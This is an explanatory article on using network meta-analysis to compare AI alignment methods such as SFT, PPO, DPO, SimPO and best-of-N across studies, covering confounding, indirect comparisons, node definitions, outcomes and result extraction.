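# Comparing AI alignment methods across studies with network meta-analysis

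## Why published results on alignment methods are hard to compare

Network meta-analysis is a statistical technique for comparing three or more treatments when no single study has tested them all. It links studies through the treatments they share. If some trials compare drug B with a placebo and others compare drug C with the same placebo, the technique estimates how B would do against C. Medical researchers developed it from the late 1980s onwards, and health agencies now use it when deciding which drugs to recommend.

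An alignment method is a procedure for making a language model behave as people want, for instance by following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Researchers have published dozens of these methods. A paper that introduces one usually reports that it beats several older ones on models and data its authors chose, and most pairs of methods have never been tested under the same conditions. Network meta-analysis could in principle fill those gaps.

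### The methods

Every alignment method starts from a base model, which here means whatever language model the researchers apply the method to. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Most papers report the SFT model's score as their lowest baseline.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on preferences instead of examples. People, or often another language model, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Researchers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The classic algorithm for this last step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model,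 and the KL divergence measures how far π's output probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Preference optimization skips the separate reward model. Its standard form, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, which lets one write the reward of a response y to a prompt x as β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses. DPO can therefore compute the reward it needs from the model's own probabilities. Training minimizes −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are these implicit rewards for the preferred and the rejected response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

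The variants alter parts of that loss. IPO uses a squared loss that pushes the gap between the two rewards toward a fixed value. KTO learns from single responses labeled "good" or "bad", so it needs no pairs. SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so SFT and preference training happen in one stage.

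Inference-time methods do not change the model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses to a prompt and a reward model selects one. Reward-guided decoding scores possible continuations while the response is being generated and favours those with higher scores. Both methods require extra computation for every query, whereas training methods require it only once, during training.

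### How a typical paper tests a method

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, proposed MixDPO, which applies DPO to preference pairs with a clear winner and SFT to pairs that are nearly tied. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on the same set of conversations, then trained them on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which holds about 61,000 pairs. They compared MixDPO with nine baselines, all forms of preference optimization, and used one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A smaller follow-up added a third base model and a second dataset but compared MixDPO with only three other methods.

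Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge model compares the tested model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Much of this design comes from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which urged other researchers to adopt its settings so that comparisons would be fairer. Many have done so, including *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), which reports results on the same two model families and also uses UltraFeedback. But the convention is far from universal. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion, along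 with two different preference datasets. It mainly compares its method with KTO and another method that learns from single labelled responses, and includes DPO and SimPO as a secondary comparison.

Neither paper shows whether MixDPO beats relative density ratio optimization. Direct comparisons between families of methods are even scarcer. Pang and colleagues did not include PPO or best-of-N among their baselines, and Meng and colleagues left the comparison of SimPO with PPO to future work.

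### What goes wrong when scores from different papers share a ranking

Ranking alignment methods by their published scores on a popular benchmark is unreliable because the same method can score very differently on different models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a narrative synthesis of more than 50 papers, includes a table that lists SimPO twice, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 31.5% on Llama-3-8B and 72.4% on Gemma-2-9B-it, a difference of about 41 points.

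Most of that gap existed before SimPO training began. Meng and colleagues listed Gemma-2-9B-it at 51.1% with no further training, which is higher than any method's score on Llama-3-8B in Raheja and Pochhi's table. The highest score in the table is 76.7%, for WPO, also on Gemma. The table supports at most a lead of about 4 points for WPO over SimPO, on the one model they share. It doesn't support a 48-point lead for WPO over PPO, because PPO's score of 28.4% was on Llama-3-8B.

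A score from one arm of a study (one method, on one model, in one experiment) mixes the effect of the method with the effects of the base model, the training data and the judge. Statisticians call this confounding, and the score alone is not enough to separate the effects. Restricting the list to one base model only partly solves this. The table below gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for three methods, all on models that could be described as "Llama-3-8B".

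| Source and setting | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-Base, GPT-4.1 as judge | 3.7 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-Instruct, GPT-4.1 as judge | not reported | 19.5 | 24.7 |
| Raheja and Pochhi, "Llama-3-8B" | 15.2 | 25.1 | 31.5 |

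In the Base setting, Meng and colleagues did the SFT themselves on public data. In the Instruct setting, they started from a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. A ranking of arms across the two settings would put no further training ahead of SimPO, because the Instruct model scores 26.0 before any further training and SimPO reaches 22.0 from the weaker Base start.

The judge matters about as much. Pang and colleagues generated new responses from the models that the SimPO team had released and had GPT-4.1 judge them. SimPO's score in the Base setting fell to less than a third of the original figure, below DPO's. Raheja and Pochhi's numbers match neither of the original settings, and their source is hard to trace because each method's row cites only a paper about the method. The paper cited for PPO dates from 2022, before Llama 3 existed.

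Training data is another confounder. Raheja and Pochhi cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. If that ratio is close to typical, a difference between two papers' scores is due more to their datasets than to their methods.

### Comparing effects instead of scores

Medical researchers faced this problem first. Patients in one trial may be sicker than patients in another, so a recovery rate of 60% on drug B in one hospital and 50% on drug C in another tells us very little about which drug is better. Within a single trial, randomization makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so the difference in their recovery rates is evidence about the drugs. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook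 published by the medical review organization Cochrane, rejects outright the option of pooling all the B groups and all the C groups across trials and comparing the two pools, because this throws away the benefit of randomization.

Researchers can make identical copies of one model, train each copy with a different method on the same data, and have the same judge evaluate the results. This serves the same purpose as randomizing patients in a clinical trial. If any result can be compared across papers, it is the difference between two arms of such a study, called the relative effect. The relative effect can vary much less than a method's score. Across the four settings in Meng and colleagues' paper (Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 and Mistral), SimPO's score ranges from 21.5 to 44.7, while its lead over DPO stays between 3.8 and 6.4 points.

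Relative effects can also be chained. Suppose that some studies compare methods A and B, others compare A and C, and none compares B with C. The advantage of C over B is then the advantage of C over A minus the advantage of B over A:

d(C over B) = d(C over A) − d(B over A)

The review *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* traces this technique to Bucher and colleagues in 1997 and describes it as the earliest and simplest of its kind. The uncertainty follows an equally short rule, set out in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*. Because the two effects come from separate studies, their errors are independent, and the variances add:

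Var(C over B) = Var(C over A) + Var(B over A)

Indirect estimates are less precise than direct ones because the variances of the two comparisons add. If every study has the same variance V, one direct study of B and C estimates their difference with variance V. An indirect estimate from two studies, one comparing B and the other comparing C with a common comparator, has variance 2V. Reducing that to V takes four studies, two for each comparison, even in the favourable case where studies of the same comparison differ only by chance.

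Meng and colleagues' results allow a worked example with a known answer. Suppose only two studies existed, one that trained Llama-3-Instruct with DPO and one that trained Llama-3-Base with SimPO, and that each also reported its SFT score. Comparing the DPO score (40.3) directly with the SimPO score (22.0) puts DPO 18 points ahead.

We compare the effects by converting each success rate p to log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because odds ratios combine by addition and subtraction on a logarithmic scale. In the first study, DPO raises the log odds from −1.046 to −0.393, an effect of 0.653. In the second, SimPO raises them from −2.717 to −1.266, an effect of 1.451. The indirect effect of SimPO over DPO is 1.451 − 0.653 = 0.798, an odds ratio of about 2.2 in SimPO's favour.

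To estimate the variances, we can treat each score as a simple proportion, p, of 805 independent prompts. This is rough because the models in a study answer the same prompts and the scores are corrected for length. The variance of each log odds is then 1/(805·p·(1−p)). Adding the variances of the two arms within each study gives 0.0116 for the DPO effect and 0.0286 for the SimPO effect. These sum to 0.0402, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.19.

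Meng and colleagues ran both methods in both settings, so the indirect estimate can be checked against direct comparisons. The direct effect of SimPO over DPO was 0.24 on Llama-3-Base and 0.18 on Llama-3-Instruct. The indirect estimate has the right sign, unlike the comparison of arms, but it is more than three times too large, and its confidence interval excludes both direct values. The same subtraction in percentage points gives SimPO a lead of 1.5, compared with direct leads of 3.8 and 4.4, so on that scale the indirect estimate is too small.

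The error came from the formula's inputs. DPO's advantage over SFT was 1.21 on Llama-3-Base but only 0.65 on Llama-3-Instruct, and the calculation used the smaller figure where the larger one applied. The SFT comparator also differed between the two settings. Meng and colleagues labelled both starting points "SFT" for simplicity, but noted that the Instruct models might have gone through full RLHF before release. An indirect comparison is valid only if the two sets of studies are similar, on average, in the factors that change the size of the effects, an assumption known as transitivity. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation across prompts but not for any failure of this assumption.

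The method can handle more than three treatments and doesn't need a single shared comparator. Chaimani and colleagues' running example, on dietary advice, links doctors to pharmacists through trials of dietitians and nurses. Similarly, a path from PPO to DPO to SimPO would yield an estimate for PPO versus SimPO, the comparison that Meng and colleagues left open. Network meta-analysis fits all such paths at once and combines this indirect evidence with direct studies where they exist.

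### How the idea grew in medicine

The reasoning is older than the 1997 formula. *The development of network meta-analysis* (Lee, 2022) begins its history with David Eddy's Confidence Profile Method of 1989, a collection of Bayesian techniques for combining medical evidence. The following year, Eddy and two co-authors explained indirect comparison using exam results. If we know how Tom's score differs from George's, and how George's differs from Bill's, we can work out how Tom's differs from Bill's and how uncertain that difference is.

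Higgins and Whitehead (1996), in *Borrowing Strength from External Trials in a Meta-Analysis*, brought several treatments into one model. They were addressing meta-analyses with only a few trials, which give a poor estimate of how much results really vary from trial to trial. Their example was the prevention of bleeding in patients with cirrhosis. Some trials compared beta-blockers with no treatment, some compared sclerotherapy (an injection that closes off the veins) with no treatment, and some compared the two directly. According to Lee, they saw little reason not to analyse all these trials together.

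Thomas Lumley's 2002 paper had the term "network meta-analysis" in its title and showed how to estimate the uncertainty of indirect comparisons across a network. His method could handle only trials with two groups, which would have excluded most of the alignment literature, where a single experiment often has many arms. The main experiment by Pang and colleagues has eleven for each base model. Lu and Ades removed the restriction in 2004, and when Lee surveyed published network meta-analyses a decade later, they cited Lu and Ades's paper most often as the origin of the method.

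Network meta-analysis was slow to spread at first. One search found seven systematic reviews that had used it by July 2007. Lee estimates 90 to 100 for 2012 alone, and 180 to 200 for 2018. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, added a section on the technique to its methods guide in 2008, and Cochrane gave it a full handbook chapter in 2019. Nearly a quarter of the NICE clinical guidelines from 2015 and 2016 used network meta-analysis or considered using it.

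Indirect comparison is now also part of the European Union's joint clinical assessments of new medicines. *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* still lists the Bucher method as an available tool, but warns that results can be less reliable when studies differ in their design, how they measure the outcome, or their mix of patients. The Llama 3 scores above involve close counterparts of all three differences.

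### What exists for alignment

Most summaries of the alignment literature have been narrative. Raheja and Pochhi classify methods by how they model preferences, how they keep the model near its starting point, and whether they train on fresh or fixed data. They use this classification to advise practitioners, and recommend SimPO as the default for most. The classification is useful even if one doubts the scores. The advice is harder to rely on, because they don't estimate the size or uncertainty of SimPO's advantage, and Pang and colleagues, using a newer judge, found that DPO beat SimPO in one of the standard settings. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) classifies the DPO family differently and tests the variants on standard benchmarks.

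Other researchers have run many methods side by side. This removes the confounding, but each study uses only one set of models, data and tuning choices. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025) covers seventeen algorithms, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues) compares four, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tests eight across several model sizes.

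As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a network meta-analysis of alignment methods, but published studies already include the shared comparisons that one would need. Pang and colleagues tested MixDPO against DPO, KTO and SimPO, and the experiments on relative density ratio optimization include the same three methods. No one has compared MixDPO and relative density ratio optimization directly, but any of the three shared methods could be used to compare them indirectly.

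## Defining the question, the methods and the network

Before collecting any results, analysts have to decide which models the comparison should apply to, what counts as one method and which outcome to compare. Someone who decides these things after seeing the scores can usually choose so that a favoured method comes out best.

### Which models the answer is for

In *Twenty years of network meta-analysis*, Ades, Welton and colleagues (2024) distinguish two uses of the technique. A broad analysis pools different products and patients to test whether a class of treatment works in principle. A narrow one estimates the effect of a specific treatment in a specific group of patients, which is what people choosing a treatment need. A 2009 Cochrane review of arthritis drugs pooled several doses and patients at different stages of treatment. The same review team later published separate network meta-analyses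 for four groups of patients and kept the doses apart.

"Does preference optimization beat SFT?" is a broad question. A developer's question is narrower: which method works best for a general chat assistant, given an open model of 7 to 9 billion parameters that has already had SFT and about 60,000 public preference pairs? Specifying the base model, its size, the data and the use excludes many studies.

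The question should specify the training data because the same algorithm can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with identical settings on five public preference datasets. For a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained with SFT, the best dataset raised the average score across 14 benchmarks by 3.9 points, UltraFeedback by 1.3, and a dataset of code preferences by 0.1.

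Model size is harder to choose freely, because most published comparisons use small open models. Li tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* used a base model with 2 billion and lists that size as a limitation. A network built from such studies has no data on frontier systems, and its confidence intervals don't include the added uncertainty of applying the results to them. Size alone could change the ranking. In Li's experiments, SimPO came last at 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The training data probably differ as well, since most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues note. A frontier lab can reasonably use a ranking from small models to decide which methods to try first, but the ranking is weak evidence of which method will perform best on a frontier model.

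### Lumping and splitting

A node is one method as the analyst defines it. Merging variants into one node is known as lumping, and keeping them apart as splitting. Lumping gives each node more studies but makes the answers less specific. Chaimani and colleagues advise setting criteria in advance so that treatments within a node are as similar as possible and the nodes are as different as possible. They cite a review that grouped electronic programmes for quitting smoking by whether the advice was generic or tailored and whether it came through one channel or several.

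How broadly to group treatments depends on the question. *Introduction to network meta-analysis* describes a review of COVID-19 treatments that gave each drug one node, whatever the dose. Ades and colleagues say that people making treatment decisions generally need doses kept separate, because they differ in cost and side effects. *Risk of Bias in Network Meta-Analysis (RoB NMA) tool* (Lunny, Higgins and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging finished analyses, gives the worst mark on this item when analysts knowingly combine treatments with different effects.

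A single node for DPO would combine versions of the method that differ in how often the model generates new responses during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this frequency while training copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, and used the same reward model throughout to rank the responses. In the offline version, the model generated all the responses before training began. In the online version, it generated new ones at every step. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

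| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 |

Offline and online DPO differ by 30 points, while online DPO and GRPO differ by 8 despite having different loss functions. These results support treating offline DPO separately from the other versions, but give little reason to separate online DPO from the version that generates new responses every ten steps.

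Even "offline" covers two cases. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline responses came from the model being trained, whereas other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a mixture, in which the model generates one batch of responses before training and researchers add it to an existing dataset. An analyst with few studies might put all of these in one node, but should say that this is an assumption.

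PPO raises the same problem through its reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. The best gold score a language model could reach depended on the size of the smaller reward model. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

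Dividing PPO into nodes by the source of its reward is more practical than dividing it by individual reward model, which would give almost every study its own node. If the reward model learns from the same preference pairs as the DPO arm, the two methods have the same information. A reward model trained elsewhere on more data gives PPO an advantage unrelated to the algorithm, so that version of PPO should have a separate node. PPO with a reward based on fixed rules should also have its own node. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* used such a reward in some experiments, combining a score for word overlap with a human summary and a penalty for length. Analysts can record the reward model's size as a possible effect modifier.

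The label a paper gives a method doesn't reliably identify the method's node in the network. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, "DPO" means online DPO, and "Best of N" means a model trained to imitate the best of N responses, not best-of-N sampling itself. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) covers another trained imitation, BoNBoN, which applies SFT to the best responses and IPO to pairs of best and worst responses. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses best-of-N to build better training pairs for DPO, which also differs from using best-of-N sampling on its own.

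A best-of-N node also includes the model that the responses are sampled from. A study that compares DPO plus best-of-16 with DPO alone measures what selection adds after DPO. That may well be less than it adds to an SFT model, because DPO has already made some poor responses less likely. "SFT with best-of-16" and "DPO with best-of-16" should therefore start as separate nodes. Component models, which *A review of methods for addressing components of interventions in meta-analysis* surveys, can link them if the effects of DPO and best-of-16 are additive.

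### Could every method have been an arm in every study?

An indirect comparison assumes that a method is missing from a study for reasons unrelated to how well it would have done. Chaimani and colleagues turn this assumption into a test called joint randomizability, which analysts can apply to each node by asking whether they can imagine a single trial that includes all the treatments. In their example of four cancer regimens, one suits only stage II patients, two suit only stage I patients, and the fourth suits both. The fourth regimen connects the others in a network, but no sensible trial could include all four.

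Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that fine-tuning methods need access to a model's parameters, which many state-of-the-art models do not provide. If a model is available only through an interface, an outside researcher can run best-of-N on it but not DPO. A study of best-of-N on such a model therefore doesn't belong in a network that compares best-of-N with training methods.

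A study's data or starting model can also rule out some methods. Researchers can turn preference pairs into the single labels that KTO uses, so almost any DPO study could have included a KTO arm. DPO needs pairs, so it cannot be used when a dataset has only one labelled response per prompt. ORPO includes its own SFT, so a study that starts from a finished SFT model cannot include ORPO in its intended form.

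Resource demands are a less clear-cut obstacle. According to *Online Preference Alignment*, PPO is hard for open-source groups to reproduce, partly because it holds four models in memory at once: the model in training, a value network, the reward model and the reference model. Leaving PPO out of a study for this reason is harmless if its resource demands are unrelated to its relative effect. But if only well-funded groups run PPO, and they also use larger models and better data, the PPO studies will differ from the rest in ways that affect the comparison.

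### N as a dose

Best-of-4 and best-of-64 are the same procedure at different strengths, much like two doses of a drug. The usual measure of strength is the KL divergence between the selected responses and the starting model's own output, for which the standard formula is

KL ≤ ln N − (N−1)/N

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the starting model can be derived from each response's rank u, the share of the starting model's output that the reward model scores lower. For one random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N responses, u has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, or ln N + (N−1)·E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] = −1/N, the result is ln N − (N−1)/N.

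Researchers long treated this formula as the exact distance, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. The derivation assumes that the model almost never produces the same response twice. If a prompt has just two equally likely answers, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula gives 3.17 for N = 64. It is a good approximation when responses are long and varied, but a poor one when a prompt has few likely answers, as with "What is the capital of France?"

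Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N beats the starting model at most N/(N+1) of the time when the same reward model selects the responses and judges the comparison. Best-of-N draws N random responses and its opponent draws one, and each of the N+1 responses is equally likely to be the best.

| N | Upper limit on KL | Upper limit on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
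| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

Independent judges may see less benefit, and a higher dose can do harm. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls as selection increasingly favors responses that the reward model overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) related the limit to the amount of preference data. In its experiments, the gain grew roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Beyond a budget of about ln M, more optimization adds no gain and may reduce quality.

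The choice of N can therefore decide how well best-of-N compares with other methods. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proved that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal for win rate, under mild conditions on the starting model and the reward model. A paper that uses best-of-4 as a baseline may be setting N too low, much as drug companies sometimes test a competitor's drug at too low a dose. Ades and colleagues' remedy is to give each dose its own node in the network. For best-of-N, an analyst could group values of N into bands chosen in advance, such as 2–8, 9–32 and 33–128, or fit a dose-response curve.

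### Matching on compute or distance

Analysts can match best-of-N and DPO on total compute only if they first specify how many queries the model will serve, because best-of-N uses extra compute on every query, while DPO uses it once, in training. Suppose that DPO training takes as much compute as generating 10 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query, so it uses more extra compute than DPO after about 670,000 queries, even if scoring the responses takes none.

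Alternatively, researchers can compare methods at the same KL distance from the starting model. A method can often get a higher reward by moving the model further away, but a model that stays close is more likely to keep the abilities it had. Researchers can measure this distance for preference optimization too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates for DPO and similar methods also follow a curve in √KL.

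Methods that move a model the same distance can still optimize it by different amounts. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some of PPO's movement may change the output without affecting the reward. Matching on distance therefore suits a developer who wants to preserve existing abilities, while matching on compute suits one mainly concerned with cost.

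### Choosing outcomes

A method that makes a model more helpful may also make it more likely to answer harmful requests. Helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and task accuracy therefore need separate networks. Lunny and colleagues warn that if trials comparing A with B measure anxiety and trials comparing B with C measure depression, the indirect comparison of A with C can be wrong for both outcomes. The same problem would arise if studies comparing SFT with DPO measured helpfulness while studies comparing DPO with PPO measured harmlessness.

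The effect of alignment training can depend on the outcome measured. When Djuhera and colleagues trained their Llama model on TuluDPO, its score rose by 9.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and fell by 1.3 on MuSR, a reasoning test. Results can also differ between two tests of the same broad skill. In Li's experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark. SimPO ranked last on GSM8K and second on MATH. "Task accuracy" may therefore need several networks.

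Some results fit none of the four categories. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* includes a task in which annotators chose responses for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and a win rate on that task can't be split into separate rates for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Drawing the network

The decision set contains the methods a developer might choose, which here are DPO, PPO, SimPO and best-of-N. Analysts can add a supplementary set of methods that nobody is considering but that connect the others, as placebo does in medicine. Here, SFT serves this purpose. Chaimani and colleagues find such additions most valuable when there are few studies per comparison, but warn that each one adds a risk of violating transitivity. Once the methods are fixed, the analysis should include every eligible study that compares any two of them.

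The network must also be connected, meaning that a chain of within-study comparisons links every pair of methods. Five nodes make ten pairs, and published papers compare some pairs much more often than others. In the table, DPO is trained on fixed data, and best-of-N is applied to an SFT model.

| Pair | How often papers supply it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | Common | Meng and colleagues; Pang and colleagues |
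| SFT and SimPO | Common | Meng and colleagues; Pang and colleagues |
| DPO and SimPO | Common | Meng and colleagues; Pang and colleagues |
| SFT and PPO | Less common | *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* |
| SFT and best-of-N | Less common | Gao and colleagues |
| DPO and PPO | Less common | Ivison and colleagues |
| PPO and best-of-N | Rare | Gao and colleagues |
| DPO and best-of-N | Rare | |
| SimPO and PPO | Rare | |
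| SimPO and best-of-N | Rare | |

SFT, DPO and SimPO form a well-studied triangle, but far fewer studies connect PPO to it. GRPO could provide another connection, because *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) covers DPO, PPO and GRPO, and Li compared a version of GRPO with SimPO. But Li measured accuracy on maths and general reasoning tests, so a network for helpfulness would not include the link between GRPO and SimPO.

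Best-of-N has the weakest connection to the network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers often include it as a baseline for RLHF methods. Gao and colleagues compared it with PPO, but they used GPT-3 models and gold reward scores, so their study would not qualify for a network about the helpfulness of current open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If no other eligible study compares best-of-N with SFT, DPO, PPO or SimPO, the network splits in two and can't be used to estimate how best-of-N compares with those methods.

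## Extracting results and putting them on one scale

Once analysts have chosen the nodes and the outcome, they enter the results of each eligible study in a database. Copying the scores is easier than recording the conditions behind them and estimating how uncertain each comparison is, sometimes from a paper that gives only a percentage.

### The extraction record

The table lists the fields required for each comparison. The example values come from Li's comparison of DPO and SFT on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

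| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | DPO, β = 0.1 |
| Baseline | SFT |
| Base model and size | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Starting checkpoint | Instruct version, for both arms |
| Training data | DPO: preference pairs the model generated from 7,473 training problems; SFT: reference solutions |
| Tuning effort | Same learning rate and schedule for both arms |
| Benchmark version | 1,319 test problems, eight worked examples in the prompt, strict answer matching |
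| Judge | None (automatic check against the correct answer) |
| Score | DPO 49.08%, SFT 54.36% |
| Reported uncertainty | Standard deviation across runs: 0.61 and 0.59 points |
| Number of seeds | Three per arm |
| Run or copied | Run by the author |

What a comparison measures depends on the starting checkpoint. Li trained the DPO and SFT models from the same Instruct checkpoint, so the comparison treated the two methods as alternatives. In Meng and colleagues' Base setting, DPO started from the SFT model, so "DPO versus SFT" measured what DPO adds after SFT. Each arm also needs its own entry for training data, because Li's two models differed in training data as well as method.

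The benchmark version should include the prompt format and the scoring rule. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching is more lenient about where the number appears. In Li's results for 7-billion-parameter models, SimPO beat DPO by 85.8% to 83.9% under strict matching but lost by 81.0% to 85.0% under flexible matching. An analyst who mixed the two rules could find either method ahead.

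The useful entry for tuning effort is the number of settings tried for each method. If a new method gets twenty trials and its baseline gets one, the new method can score higher even if the two are equally good.

A seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Li first trained models with DPO using three seeds and got exactly 51.18% each time, because the data-shuffling software ignored the seed. Li then fixed the bug and retrained the models to get the scores in the table. Analysts should therefore copy the score for each seed where a paper gives it, and treat a spread of zero as a sign of a possible bug.

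Anyone extracting results also needs to find out what a "±" stands for. Li's figures are standard deviations calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by one less than the number of runs, which gives 0.75 points for DPO and 0.72 for SFT. A standard error is smaller than a standard deviation because it describes the average of several runs. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a review of meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research, traced 60% of the very large effects to a mix-up between standard errors and standard deviations.

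### Copied numbers and shared checkpoints

The same baseline score in two papers may come from a single experiment. Jiang, Dang and Tong (2023), in *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research*, collected published results on efficient language models and found that more than half appeared in at least two papers. They could not tell whether the later authors had rerun the experiments or reused the numbers.

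Counting a copied result as new evidence makes the estimate look too precise. Suppose one study compares DPO with SFT and reports a standard error of 0.055, and four later papers reprint both scores. Treating all five results as independent reduces the standard error to 0.055/√5, or about 0.025, even though the reprints add no new data.

Copying only the baseline causes a different error. If authors run their new method themselves but take the DPO score from an earlier paper, the two scores come from different laboratories, and other differences between those laboratories confound the comparison. Only arms that the authors ran themselves should enter the network, so a study with just one such arm contributes no comparison.

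Medical researchers have made similar mistakes in leading journals. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) describes a meta-analysis that included one trial twice, once by itself and once as part of a pooled analysis. Another meta-analysis, on antibiotics for ear infections, counted control groups twice. One trial had 197 patients on a short course and 178 and 189 on two long courses. The meta-analysis entered it as two trials with 375 and 386 patients, counting the 197 short-course patients in both. An alignment researcher would repeat the first mistake by including the same score twice, once from its original paper and once from a survey such as Raheja and Pochhi's.

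Studies can also share trained models. Pang and colleagues scored the SimPO team's released models, which gives new evidence about the judge but not about whether retraining would give the same result. The analyst should treat their paper and the original SimPO paper as two measurements of one training run, or keep only one of them. Studies that start from the same public SFT checkpoint are also linked, though more weakly, since any quirk of that checkpoint affects all their results.

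To find duplicates, analysts can sort the results by benchmark, base model and method and look for scores that match to the last decimal. On GSM8K, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.076 points. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, two independent runs will match exactly about 3% of the time, and both arms of a comparison will match less than 0.1% of the time. A match on both arms is therefore strong evidence of copying, while a match on one score is weaker evidence because it can happen by chance. For example, Li's DPO and SFT models with 0.5 billion parameters both scored 33.97%.

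When scores match, the analyst traces them to the paper that reports the original experiment and marks the rest as copies. If two studies overlap only in part, analysts usually keep the larger or more complete one. *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* notes that this loses any data found only in the other study. If the origin of a number remains unclear, analysts can run the analysis with and without it.

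Duplicates can also arise within a study, when it reports several versions of one benchmark. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tested the effect of duplicates on model rankings built from 148 benchmarks. Listing some benchmarks more than once, with equal weight for every listing, moved models by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to similar benchmarks reduced this to 0.63. In a network for maths accuracy, each arm should have one GSM8K score, under a scoring rule chosen in advance.

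### From accuracies to a log odds ratio

Li's scores convert to log odds as follows:

DPO: ln(0.4908/0.5092) = −0.037

SFT: ln(0.5436/0.4564) = 0.175

The effect of DPO relative to SFT is −0.037 − 0.175 = −0.21. DPO's odds of solving a problem are about 0.81 times those of SFT.

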